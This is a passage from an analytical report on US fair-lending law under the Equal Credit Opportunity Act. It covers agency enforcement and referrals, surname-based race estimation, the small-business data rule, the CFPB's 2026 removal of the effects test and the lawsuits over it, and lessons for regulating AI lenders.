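| Private plaintiffs | The creditor that harmed them | Their own experience, then the lender's records if a court orders disclosure |

A few other agencies have small roles, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission for stockbrokers, according to *Fair Lending* (2008), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

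The division matters most for lenders outside banking. A bank examiner can ask for loan files without suspecting a violation, while the FTC needs a reason to open an investigation. Between 2001 and 2023, the FTC referred two lending matters to the Justice Department and the FDIC referred 329, according to the Justice Department (2024). Those figures exaggerate the contrast, because the FTC does not have to refer cases and can sue by itself. For example, it sued two car dealership groups, Napleton and Passport, over the extra interest they charged some customers.

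### From an examination to a settlement

Federal bank examiners share a set of procedures for checking whether banks lend fairly. They first look at the bank's own controls against discrimination, then at its policies and lending. To test refusals, they can compare borderline applications, looking for rejected minority applicants whose finances were as good as those of approved white applicants.

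ECOA requires bank regulators to refer a matter to the Justice Department when they have reason to believe that a lender has engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination. The department either investigates or returns the case to the regulator. It tends to return a case if the practice has stopped and is unlikely to recur, if the violation looks accidental, or if few people suffered much harm. It is more likely to keep a case if only a court could stop the practice or compensate the victims, or if lenders might otherwise treat the cost of getting caught as a business expense.

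The Federal Reserve referred Patriot Bank in Memphis to the Justice Department, which alleged that from 2015 to at least 2020 the bank had avoided providing mortgage services in majority-Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. The department announced its lawsuit and the settlement on the same day in January 2024. Patriot agreed to put at least $1.3 million into subsidised loans for those neighbourhoods and $600,000 into advertising and community partnerships. The main benefits went to future borrowers, so a family that gave up on a mortgage in 2015 may have got nothing.

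A referral can also lead to a lawsuit that recovers no money. In December 2023 the CFPB and the Justice Department sued Colony Ridge, a Texas land developer and lender, alleging that it targeted tens of thousands of Hispanic borrowers with false statements and predatory loans. After the change of administration, the Justice Department settled without a penalty or restitution, and the CFPB dropped its claims, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported.

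Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for an agency to act. In *Connolly v. Lanham*, two homeowners alleged that an appraiser had undervalued their house because they were Black and that a lender had then refused to refinance their mortgage. In August 2023 a federal court in Maryland let much of the case proceed, holding that a lender breaks the law if it relies on an appraisal it knows or should know to be discriminatory. But most applicants have no comparison that would suggest discrimination, and lawyers have only a modest financial incentive to take these cases. Congress capped punitive damages in class actions at $500,000 in 1976 and has never raised the cap, which has since lost about four-fifths of its value to inflation.

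### Recent cases and referrals

Regulators made 23 ECOA referrals to the Justice Department in 2022 and 33 in 2023, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues 2023 Annual Fair Lending Report* (2024). The CFPB's referrals rose from five to 18, while the other agencies' referrals fell from 18 to 15. The Justice Department counts 37 for 2023 because it includes four that the OCC made only under the Fair Housing Act. In 2024 the CFPB made four referrals and resolved three public fair lending cases, according to Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026).

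The Justice Department returned 24 of the 37 referrals from 2023 and investigated the other 13. The system was good at finding redlining, which was the issue in 12 of those 13 cases. The other was the Colony Ridge case. The department sent back all seven of the CFPB's referrals about lenders that made price exceptions for only some borrowers. It also sent back every referral that did not involve race or national origin, including five from the credit union regulator about age. The regulators could still act on the returned cases themselves, and some had asked to do so.

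Redlining cases have little to do with credit-scoring models. In the six settlements the department describes in detail, it complained about where the banks put their branches and loan officers and how they advertised. These practices affect who applies for a loan, before a model scores any application. So even in a busy year, the most visible enforcement of ECOA provided little evidence of how well the law controls the technology in Burt's example.

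JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that CFPB examiners found car lenders using scoring models with more than a thousand inputs, some of which might have been proxies for prohibited bases. The lenders also hadn't checked whether their methods for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices were accurate. An individual borrower could hardly have discovered either problem, so examinations are especially valuable for automated lending.

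The CFPB then cut back its examinations. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* says that the agency cited no fair lending violations and made no referrals from October 2024 to December 2025. New leaders reviewed 80 open examinations of all kinds, closed 66 of them, and told the firms involved that any earlier communication about possible violations was void. They also planned at least 50 per cent fewer examinations, gave up disparate impact, and said they would concentrate on intentional discrimination with identified victims. This approach is poorly suited to scoring models, because a model has no intentions and the people it discriminates against rarely know that it has happened.

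Other regulators continued to check for lending discrimination. The Federal Reserve said at a webinar in December 2025 that its examiners were still looking for redlining and pricing disparities, according to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed's 2025 Interagency Webinar*. Dividing enforcement among agencies gives a law some protection if one agency changes its policy, though a bank regulator cannot examine the non-bank lenders that the CFPB does not examine.

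The CFPB's new leaders defended the change by citing the case of Townstone, a Chicago-area mortgage firm with about ten employees and a radio show. They wrote that their predecessors had selected the firm using a statistical screen for redlining, then used software to search its broadcasts for offensive remarks, all without a customer complaint. In March 2025 the agency asked a court to cancel its settlement with the firm, but the court refused. The worry about screens is fair, because a firm that small receives few applications, so chance or its choice of advertising can produce a large disparity. But people discouraged from applying may never learn what happened, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was discouraged. Regulators can also use a screen to decide where to look without treating it as proof.

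### Why regulators often do not know applicants' race or sex

For mortgages, regulators know the race and sex of most applicants. The Federal Reserve began requiring mortgage lenders to ask for this information in 1976, and since 1989 Congress has required many of them to report it publicly under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. So regulators can compare a bank with its competitors in the same city before they open any files. For instance, the Justice Department alleged that other lenders drew applications from majority-Black and Hispanic parts of Jacksonville at three times the rate of Ameris Bank.

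Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about or record an applicant's race or sex for car loans, credit cards and most other credit. The Federal Reserve reasoned that lenders would be less likely to discriminate on facts they had not collected. In 1999 it proposed letting lenders collect the data voluntarily, but in 2003, after more than 600 comments, it kept the ban. It feared that the data would be misused, and it expected lenders to collect it too inconsistently for anyone to compare.

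GAO interviewed researchers, regulators, lenders and consumer groups about that decision. Many doubted the first reason, because a banker who meets a business owner can already see the owner's race and sex. Most accepted the second, since few lenders would volunteer for extra scrutiny and those that did would probably have the best records. This is a good argument against voluntary collection, but it supports compulsory collection at least as much as a ban.

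Misuse of race data is also less of a concern when a model makes lending decisions than when a loan officer does, because the lender can store the data in a separate database that the model never uses.

Since 2003 Regulation B has allowed lenders to collect the data for a "self-test" of their own compliance. If the lender corrects any likely violation, the results are privileged, which means regulators generally cannot demand them. The privilege encourages lenders to look for problems, but it leaves regulators relying on estimates even when the lender has better information.

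#### Guessing from names and addresses

In 2008 examiners who had consulted their agency's staff could assume an applicant was Hispanic based on surname, female based on first name, or Black based on the census tract where they lived. GAO pointed out that these assumptions could be wrong, since some first names are used by both sexes and not everyone in a mostly Black neighbourhood is Black. A regional Federal Reserve Bank had complained that without proper data its examiners could not conduct thorough fair lending examinations of these loans or fully review complaints.

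The CFPB later used a more refined method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which researchers at the Rand Corporation had developed for health data. It combines the surname and the address into a probability:

chance of belonging to a group, given surname and area ∝ (share of people with that surname who belong to the group) × (share of the group's members who live in that area)

Suppose 60 per cent of people with the applicant's surname are white, 30 per cent are Black and 10 per cent belong to other groups. The surname alone would suggest that she is white. Her neighbourhood is home to four of every 100,000 Black Americans, but only one of every 100,000 white Americans and one of every 100,000 people in other groups. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 60 × 1 = 60 for white, 30 × 4 = 120 for Black and 10 × 1 = 10 for other groups. Dividing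 each product by their total of 190 gives a 63 per cent chance that she is Black and a 32 per cent chance that she is white.

The method assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. A Black borrower with a common surname in a mostly white suburb will wrongly appear white. Such borrowers may well be richer than average, so the errors are not random.

Mistakes about applicants' race can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants. If 30 per cent of the people whom an examiner labels Black are white, and 10 per cent of those labelled white are Black, the approval rates for the labelled groups will be about 78 and 66 per cent. The real gap of 20 points will appear to be only 12. Mistakes can also exaggerate a gap, for example if the white people mislabelled as Black live in poor neighbourhoods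 and have lower incomes than other white applicants. A regulator can use these estimates to choose which lenders to examine, but they are an unreliable basis for deciding how much compensation a lender owes, or to whom.

GAO found that agencies put most of their resources into mortgages, partly because mortgage data were available. This probably helps explain why redlining dominates the later cases. Discrimination in car loans or credit cards could be just as common, but regulators had less data with which to find it.

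### The exception for small businesses

In another report in 2009, GAO said that missing data limited regulators' ability to identify discrimination, and suggested that Congress consider requiring more data. Congress required more for business credit in 2010, through Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that created the CFPB. Section 1071 amended ECOA to make lenders collect and report data on credit applications from small businesses and from businesses owned by women or minorities.

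Lenders still have not had to report any data. The CFPB held a hearing in 2017, published a proposal in 2021 and issued a rule in March 2023, according to the CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking*. Lenders challenged that rule in three courts, and each court suspended the deadlines for the firms involved. The agency postponed compliance for everyone in 2024 and 2025, then issued a narrower rule on 1 May 2026. Lenders must begin collecting data on 1 January 2028 and reporting it in 2029, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, so reporting will start 19 years after Congress passed the law.

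CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) sets out what changed:

- The rule now covers lenders that make at least 1,000 eligible loans in each of two consecutive years, up from 100.
- A small business is one with annual revenue of $1 million or less, down from $5 million.
- Farm loans, small-dollar loans and merchant cash advances (money repaid from a shop's future sales) are exempt.
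- Lenders no longer have to report the price of a loan or the reasons for refusing one.

Dropping pricing data is the most damaging of these changes for enforcement. A lender could approve Black and white owners at the same rate but charge Black owners two percentage points more interest, and the data would not show the difference. The CFPB argues that starting small will produce better data and disrupt lending less, and that it can add requirements later. Mortgage reporting did grow this way over 50 years, but the Federal Reserve issued the first rules within about a year of the 1975 act, so lenders and regulators had time to learn from them. The case for starting small would have been much stronger in 2011.

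To address the old fear that lenders would misuse demographic data, the 2023 rule also shielded some of it from the staff who decide on loans. If that works for small-business loans, there seems to be little reason for Regulation B to forbid the same arrangement for car loans.

### Whether ECOA reduced discrimination

The ban on recording race and sex also makes it hard to measure what ECOA achieved, because for most kinds of credit nobody has good data on approval rates by group from before the law to after it. Early researchers had little evidence to use. James Burns published an empirical analysis of the act in 1979, only about two years after the wider version took effect. Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Durkin subtitled their 1989 survey of the theory and evidence "An Agnostic Review of the Literature".

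Comparing women's credit in 1970 and 1990 would not show how much the law achieved, because much else changed. More women had earnings of their own. Credit scoring made it cheaper for lenders to assess applicants they didn't know, and lenders competed harder for customers. Lenders that turned away reliable women were losing money, so some would have changed their policies without any law.

A better study would compare states that had banned credit discrimination against women before Congress did with states that had not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the approval rate for women rose from 50 to 65 per cent in states where ECOA was new, and from 55 to 65 per cent in states that already had such laws. The estimated effect of the federal act would be the difference between the two increases, 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points, and the other ten points would be attributed to changes that happened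 everywhere. Even this estimate would be valid only if, without the act, women's approval rates would have risen equally in both groups of states.

The law and the technology also helped each other, which makes their effects harder to separate. Regulation B requires lenders that report to credit bureaus to report an account used by both spouses in both names. Married women could therefore build credit records, without which scoring models would have had little information about them. Cheap scoring also made those records more valuable to the women.

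#### What later studies found

Most of the later evidence concerns how much unequal treatment remained. It cannot show how much there would have been without ECOA.

The best evidence on business loans in GAO's review comes from a Federal Reserve survey of small firms. All eight studies of minority-owned businesses found that lenders refused them more often or charged them more than white-owned firms, even after allowing for risk. Two used the 1998 survey and found that Black-owned businesses were about twice as likely to be refused. The researchers accounted for owners' credit scores, wealth and bankruptcies, and for each firm's profits, assets, industry and location, and still could not rule out discrimination. But borrowers reported the information themselves, sometimes long after applying, and the survey did not cover each lender's standards.

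The CFPB tried a more direct method in a pilot study in two counties, sending Black and white testers with similar business profiles to ask about loans. Lenders expressed interest in 23 per cent of the Black testers and 40 per cent of the white ones, according to Hudson Cook's *CFPB Bites of the Month*. They steered 59 per cent of the Black testers and 39 per cent of the white ones towards credit cards or home equity loans. Two counties are too few to represent the country. This kind of testing needs no demographic records, because the investigators choose the testers, but it is much harder to use on a scoring model, which would look up each tester's real credit file.

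The results are better for women. Some of the studies GAO reviewed found no evidence that women-owned businesses were refused credit significantly more often, or charged significantly higher rates, than businesses owned by white men. This is consistent with ECOA having worked, but also with women's finances and bankers' attitudes having changed on their own. The discrimination that first prompted the law has not quite disappeared. The Federal Reserve's only referral to the Justice Department in 2023 concerned a lender's demands for a spouse's signature, and the department returned the referral.

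Alicia Munnell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected financial details missing from the public data on mortgage applications in the Boston area. In 1996 they reported that lenders had refused 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants, and estimated that lenders would have refused 20 per cent of white applicants with the same finances and properties. Critics disputed the data's quality and the choice of statistical model. Bartlett, Morse and their colleagues later found differences in interest rates among borrowers of equal risk, so unequal treatment in mortgages probably lasted well into the age of automated decisions.

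Car loans show how a person can reintroduce a disparity after a model has scored the borrower. A lender may set a rate based on the buyer's credit score and then let the dealer add a markup. Black and Hispanic buyers alleged in a series of class actions that they paid higher markups than white buyers, and the parties settled every case. GAO found only one national study of car lending that met its standards. In that study, about 40 per cent of minority households with good credit paid relatively high rates on new-car loans compared with similar white households. Two studies of credit card rates had conflicting results.

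ECOA probably helped to end open rules against women, such as discounting a wife's income, because such rules were easy to find and impossible to defend after 1975. The evidence that it reduced hidden racial discrimination is much weaker. Step 5 of Burt's argument, that the narrow laws worked, is therefore plausible for part of what ECOA forbids and unproven for the rest.

### A case against an AI lender

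In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that had used AI-based underwriting models since 2014 (ABA Banking Journal, *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025). The state relied on its own consumer protection law and on ECOA (Today's General Counsel, *Massachusetts Settles AI Bias Case with Student Loan Firm*, 2025).

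One of the model's inputs was the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college, so an applicant with excellent finances could lose points because former students of the same college had failed to repay. The attorney general alleged that this input was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Another rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and had sent inaccurate adverse action notices (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025)).

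Earnest agreed to drop the college default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies for its use of AI, and report regularly to the state. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case sets no precedent. It is still good evidence that a state can apply old laws to a modern lender's model, down to a single input.

The Earnest case is a weaker example of detection. The company had used such models for about 11 years by the time of the settlement. The duties to test and govern AI apply only to Earnest, so another student lender using the same input would have to draw its own conclusions from a press release.

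### Which weaknesses come from the narrow design

Several of ECOA's worst problems come from choices that Congress or an agency could have made differently. Regulators lack data on car loans because the Federal Reserve banned collecting it in Regulation B, but the mortgage rules require such data, so a narrow regime can do so. The CFPB could have issued the small-business rule years earlier. Congress could have raised the cap on damages or made one agency responsible for enforcing ECOA against every lender. But Congress left enforcement with existing regulators partly because they already examined the banks, and any narrow law that relies on existing regulators will tend to divide enforcement the way their jurisdictions are already divided.

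A single AI regulator would face some of the same problems. An applicant would still see only her own refusal, so she could not compare it with decisions on other applicants. New leaders could close an AI commission's examinations as quickly as the CFPB closed its own, and if the commission were the only enforcer, there might be nobody like the Massachusetts attorney general to continue enforcing the law.

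Narrow laws cause problems when the same fault appears in several industries. A bank examiner may learn how to find a bad proxy among a lender's thousand inputs, but has no authority over an employer whose hiring software uses the same proxy. Employment regulators have to find it themselves, with their own staff and under their own statute, unless the bank examiner tells them about it.

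## How the law's rules change: from the 1977 effects test to its removal in 2026

ECOA is a short statute, and most of lenders' detailed duties are in Regulation B and its official commentary. Regulators also issue guidance, such as the CFPB's circulars on adverse action notices, which they can withdraw by publishing a notice. To change a regulation, an agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision, but it doesn't need a vote in Congress. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B until 2011, used this process to keep the law up to date, and the CFPB used it in 2026 to remove the effects test, which had been in place since 1977.

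### How the Federal Reserve filled gaps in the statute

The 1974 act protects "applicants", people who apply for credit. If a lender had put up a sign saying it lent only to men, a woman who read it and walked away would arguably have had no claim. The Board closed this gap in October 1975, in the first version of Regulation B, by forbidding lenders to discourage people from applying. It relied on a clause that let it make "adjustments and exceptions" to carry out the act's purposes or prevent evasion. In 1991 Congress told regulators to refer patterns of discouragement to the Justice Department, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the rule in the Townstone case.

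The effects test had a weaker basis, because ECOA does not mention it. A Senate committee wrote in its report on the 1976 amendments that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and that *Griggs*, a Supreme Court employment case, should guide them. A House report was similar. In January 1977 the Board added a footnote to Regulation B saying that Congress had intended an effects test. According to the CFPB, the Board cited only those reports as its reason.

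The footnote gradually came to look like settled law, although nobody had given the test a stronger legal basis. The Board explained the test in its official commentary in 1985. In 1994 the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve, the FTC and several other agencies jointly accepted that ECOA covered disparate impact, as NCLC notes. When the CFPB reissued Regulation B in 2011, it moved the footnote into the main text but described its changes as non-substantive.

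In 1991 Congress wrote rules for proving disparate impact into employment law, but it amended ECOA the same year without adding similar rules. It also declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

### The rule of April 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November the CFPB proposed its rule removing the effects test and allowed about a month for comments, over Thanksgiving. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule. When commenters objected to its consequences, the agency replied that "policy cannot override the law". It adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

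The CFPB deleted the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for it. The agency also changed two other parts of the regulation.

The new rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants. It covers only words and images, while the old commentary covered a lender's "acts or practices". The lender must also have known, or had reason to know, that a reasonable person would expect worse treatment because of a prohibited basis. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging everyone else. The commentary now lists statements a lender may make, including support for local police and advice to check a neighbourhood's crime statistics. The CFPB said the old rule had discouraged lenders from speaking about matters of public interest.

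This change could matter as much as the loss of the effects test. Most recent redlining cases were partly about where banks put their branches, and a decision not to open a branch does not involve words or images. Regulators can still bring such cases over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, but that law does not cover most business loans or credit cards. NCLC also expects lenders to offer their best products only to chosen groups through online advertising.

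The CFPB also restricted special purpose credit programmes. In 1976 Congress allowed lenders to reserve some credit for people who would otherwise have trouble getting it, but commercial lenders had to meet standards set by regulation. For example, a bank could offer a loan only to Black first-time buyers. Commercial lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They can still use another prohibited basis, such as age, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been refused credit because of it, which comes close to requiring lenders to prove that they would have broken the law.

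Regulators then withdrew their earlier advice on these programmes. The CFPB dropped an advisory on how to set one up, calling it "now outdated" (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). On 25 August, seven agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged the programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Some banks had already ended their programmes because they saw the change coming, according to *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026).

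### The CFPB's argument from the text

The CFPB begins its case with ECOA's main prohibition, under which a creditor may not "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a listed characteristic. The agency argues that these words are about why a lender acts, and that Congress uses different words when it wants to cover effects.

Its best example is the federal law on age discrimination at work, which the Supreme Court considered in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). One paragraph of that law forbids employers to discriminate because of age, and justices on both sides of the case agreed that it did not cover disparate impact. The next paragraph forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. Four justices read this paragraph as covering disparate impact, but ECOA only has wording like that of the first paragraph.

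The CFPB reads *Inclusive Communities* (2015) in the same way. In that case the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It gave "central importance" to a phrase that forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The phrase covers actions with that result, whatever the motive, and ECOA has no similar wording.

But the Court also applied disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which has no such phrase. The CFPB answers that the Court hardly explained this step and simply cited *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979). The statute in that case banned discrimination right after banning practices with disproportionate results, so it made sense to read the two bans alike. The home-loan section also exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics, which would be pointless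 if the section covered only intentional discrimination.

ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, have a purpose even if the act does not cover disparate impact. For example, its permission to use age in a sound scoring system protects lenders from a charge of disparate treatment.

The CFPB argues that Congress votes on statutes, not committee reports, and that the Supreme Court has never found disparate-impact liability in a law on the strength of reports alone. The agency also finds few court rulings that Congress might have accepted. Nine federal appeals courts had agreed that the Fair Housing Act covered disparate impact by the time Congress amended it. Only four have dealt with the question under ECOA. Two assumed without deciding that the act covered disparate impact, and two held that it did but said little about the text.

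### The critics' reply

The critics' best argument is also about the home-loan section, which is the closest provision to ECOA that the Supreme Court has interpreted. It covers many of the same lenders and, like ECOA, forbids them to "discriminate". Under the CFPB's reading, a bank's mortgage policy could violate the home-loan section through its effects but comply with ECOA, although the two have nearly the same wording.

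Critics add that Congress knew what "discriminate" could mean. *Griggs* was three years old when ECOA became law, and a witness cited it at a hearing on the bill. The witness warned against defining "discriminate" as making an "invidious distinction", because courts might take this to require intent, and the subcommittee dropped the definition. In 1976 the Senate committee named *Griggs* as a guide. Some supporters of the new rule object that this was two years after Congress chose the key words. But the CFPB itself says Congress re-enacted all of ECOA in 1976, so the 1976 reports were about the words now in force.

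Another argument for the effects test comes from ECOA's section on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation "was intentional". Critics say this implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. It could have made the better argument that ECOA also requires lenders to send notices, which they can fail to do by accident, so the phrase would make sense even without an effects test.

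Critics also point out that Congress wanted lenders to make credit available fairly and impartially. They argue that a pointless requirement that excludes reliable borrowers defeats that purpose, whatever the lender intended.

The history clearly favours the critics, while the text slightly favours the CFPB. However, the home-loan section makes it hard to accept the agency's claim that ECOA's wording is too plain for history to matter. The current Supreme Court usually puts the text first, so the CFPB could well win there. The law firm Greenberg Traurig rightly calls the outcome unclear in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

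### Why courts no longer defer to the agency

For forty years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine named after the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision. Under *Chevron*, the CFPB could probably have defended either reading of ECOA, and each new director could have switched between them. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the Court described that meaning as "fixed at the time of enactment". They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially one adopted soon after the law passed and then kept, which helps the 1977 reading more than the 2026 one.

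A refused applicant can therefore still sue under ECOA over a policy's effects, but NCLC points out that the claim would succeed only if the court rejected the CFPB's interpretation. ECOA also protects lenders that follow the agency's official interpretations in good faith, so an applicant who persuades the court might still get no money.

Because of *Loper Bright*, a Supreme Court ruling on the effects test would last longer than the CFPB's rule. If the Court held that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, only Congress could restore the test. If it held that ECOA does, no future CFPB could remove the test. One industry commenter wanted the CFPB to delete the old language and leave the question to the courts, but the agency stated its own view in the regulation.

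The other two changes are easier to undo. Congress expressly gave the CFPB power to make adjustments and to set standards for commercial lenders' credit programmes. Courts will mainly ask whether the CFPB stayed within that power and explained itself properly. A future director could restore the old rules through the same process its current leadership used to replace them.

### The lawsuits

In May, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy, and the companies BLDS and SolasAI challenged the rule in a federal court in Washington (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). BLDS tests lenders' models for discrimination, so it has both expertise and a commercial interest in the effects test.

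The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB failed to justify reversing a long-standing policy. They also object to the short comment period, the cost-benefit analysis, and the agency's failure to consult a panel of small businesses, and they dispute the acting director's authority to issue the rule. If they win only on procedure, the CFPB could correct its mistakes and issue the rule again.

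They did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the two sides agreed to ask her for a decision without a trial.

On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit, in Massachusetts, against all three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, so its account of the rule comes from an opponent in court.

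### The Federal Trade Commission's reversal

On 7 August the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, though it will still pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA. It also agreed to relax some obligations in earlier settlements with the car dealership groups Napleton and Passport. The vote was 2–0, according to the FTC.

The FTC argued in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, so officials can choose their targets for political reasons. This is a serious objection to giving enforcers wide discretion. The FTC also said that the defence of business need often gives little protection in practice, but this is less convincing in lending, where companies usually succeed in showing such a need.

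The FTC also gave up a much broader theory, that discrimination is an "unfair" practice forbidden by its general consumer law, which covers most of the economy. A majority of commissioners had begun treating discrimination this way in 2022. One commissioner had called the law a "gap-filler" for industries without their own rules against discrimination. The present commissioners replied that Congress had written such rules only for particular sectors and that the FTC could not extend them to the rest.

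The broad theory lasted less than four years. The commissioners ended it with a policy statement, without amending a regulation or persuading a court. They still accept that they must act against intentional discrimination under ECOA, because the statute plainly forbids it.

### The states' response

Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, and neither the CFPB nor the FTC can repeal those laws. New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law. In May, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

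Place (2026) reported on 3 September, in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, that California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up its enforcement of laws against discrimination in lending and housing. For such a bill to become law, the governor must sign it or at least not veto it.

State laws also limit how much lenders can gain from the federal change. One commenter on the CFPB's proposal expected banks to keep much the same compliance programmes, since states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. This is plausible for a large bank that lends in many states, but a lender that issues only credit cards or car loans in states with weaker laws has more freedom.

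### What survived and why

The protections that survived mostly had a basis outside the CFPB's regulation.

| Protection | Main legal basis | What it would take to remove it | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on intentional discrimination | ECOA | An act of Congress | In force |
| Reasons for refusing credit | ECOA, with details in Regulation B | An act of Congress, or a new regulation for the details | In force |
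| Applicants' right to sue | ECOA | An act of Congress | In force |
| Effects test for mortgages | Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | An act of Congress or a new Supreme Court decision | In force |
| Effects test for other credit | Regulation B | A new regulation | Removed, though courts may disagree |
| Ban on discouraging applicants | Regulation B | A new regulation | Narrowed |
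| Advice on special credit programmes | Guidance | A notice | Withdrawn |
| State bans on credit discrimination | State law | State action, or a federal law that overrides the states | In force in nearly every state |

The effects test under ECOA is best compared with the one in housing law. The housing department proposed in January to repeal its own regulation on disparate impact, but NCLC notes that plaintiffs could still rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*. There was no such decision under ECOA, so the CFPB could remove the test from federal enforcement on its own.

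ECOA still bans intentional discrimination, but enforcement is not guaranteed because the CFPB has cut back the examinations that might uncover violations.

### Would a single regulator be easier to reverse?

Dividing the work under ECOA among federal agencies seems to have caused little delay when the administration changed policy. It had to make changes at the CFPB, the FTC and several other bodies, but they all followed the same presidential order, and the main changes took less than a year and a half. A single regulator's policy might therefore not have been much easier to reverse, even though a new president would have had to replace the leadership of only one agency.

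Congress kept most car dealers outside the CFPB's authority, so the Federal Reserve Board still has its own version of Regulation B for them. The CFPB had copied its regulation from the Board's, including the effects test, and the April rule did not change the Board's version. But the FTC, which normally enforces ECOA against dealers, no longer brings effects-test cases, so little federal enforcement of the test remains.

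The states were a much stronger obstacle because their officials do not answer to the President. A federal AI regulator that worked alongside state laws might therefore be no easier to reverse than the present system. If Congress instead gave the regulator exclusive authority and overrode state laws, one change of leadership could remove most protections nationwide.

Congress was able to forbid credit discrimination in one sentence because it already understood the wrong. It knows much less about what future AI systems will do, so it would probably give a single AI regulator broad powers and leave most duties to regulation. The regulator could then respond quickly to new dangers, but its later leaders could drop its rules almost as quickly. The FTC's use of its power over "unfair" practices shows how little of a broad power may remain when new officials read it narrowly.

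Easy reversal has advantages too, because early rules for a new technology will contain mistakes that an agency should be able to correct. If the CFPB is right about ECOA, the Board imposed a form of liability in 1977 that Congress had never enacted, and there should be some way to undo that.

Congress can get some of both by putting a duty in the statute and leaving the methods to regulation. It did this with the duty to give reasons for refusing credit, which has survived several changes in official guidance. It could have done the same with the effects test in 1976 by moving the Senate committee's sentence about effects from the report into the bill. The CFPB would then have needed an act of Congress to remove the test.

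## Other narrow laws for new technologies and how they fared

Burt's claim was about narrow laws in general, and ECOA could be an unusually good or bad example. Other well-known narrow laws deal with credit cards, personal data and biotechnology, and since 2021 cities and states have passed some for AI. These laws cover enough different problems to suggest when the approach works, though they are not a random sample.

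### Credit cards and the cost of fraud

Brookings' *AI needs more regulation, not less* opens with an example of successful regulation, the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974. In the early 1970s, card companies made customers pay for purchases by thieves. The Act limited customers' liability, the public came to trust cards, and card use grew. The payment networks could no longer pass on their fraud losses, so they used neural networks to spot unusual purchases. Like Burt, the essay opposes a federal AI commission, but it recommends that Congress write new rules for particular industries before harm occurs.

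The essay credits the wrong law for the $50 limit on cardholders' liability, which Congress set in October 1970. The list of amendments in the U.S. Congress' *Consumer Credit Protection Act* (1968) places the credit card provisions in the 1970 statute that created the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Fair Credit Billing Act came four years later, in the same statute as ECOA. Time reported on the limit in the week it took effect, early in 1971. In *Credit Card Service Corporation*, a 1974 opinion by Bazelon, an appeals court had to interpret the 1970 amendments in a dispute over an FTC order that a company disclose the limit in its advertising.

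The 1974 act mainly covers mistakes on bills. A customer who finds one has 60 days to write to the card company, which must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles. Until then, the company can't try to collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue.

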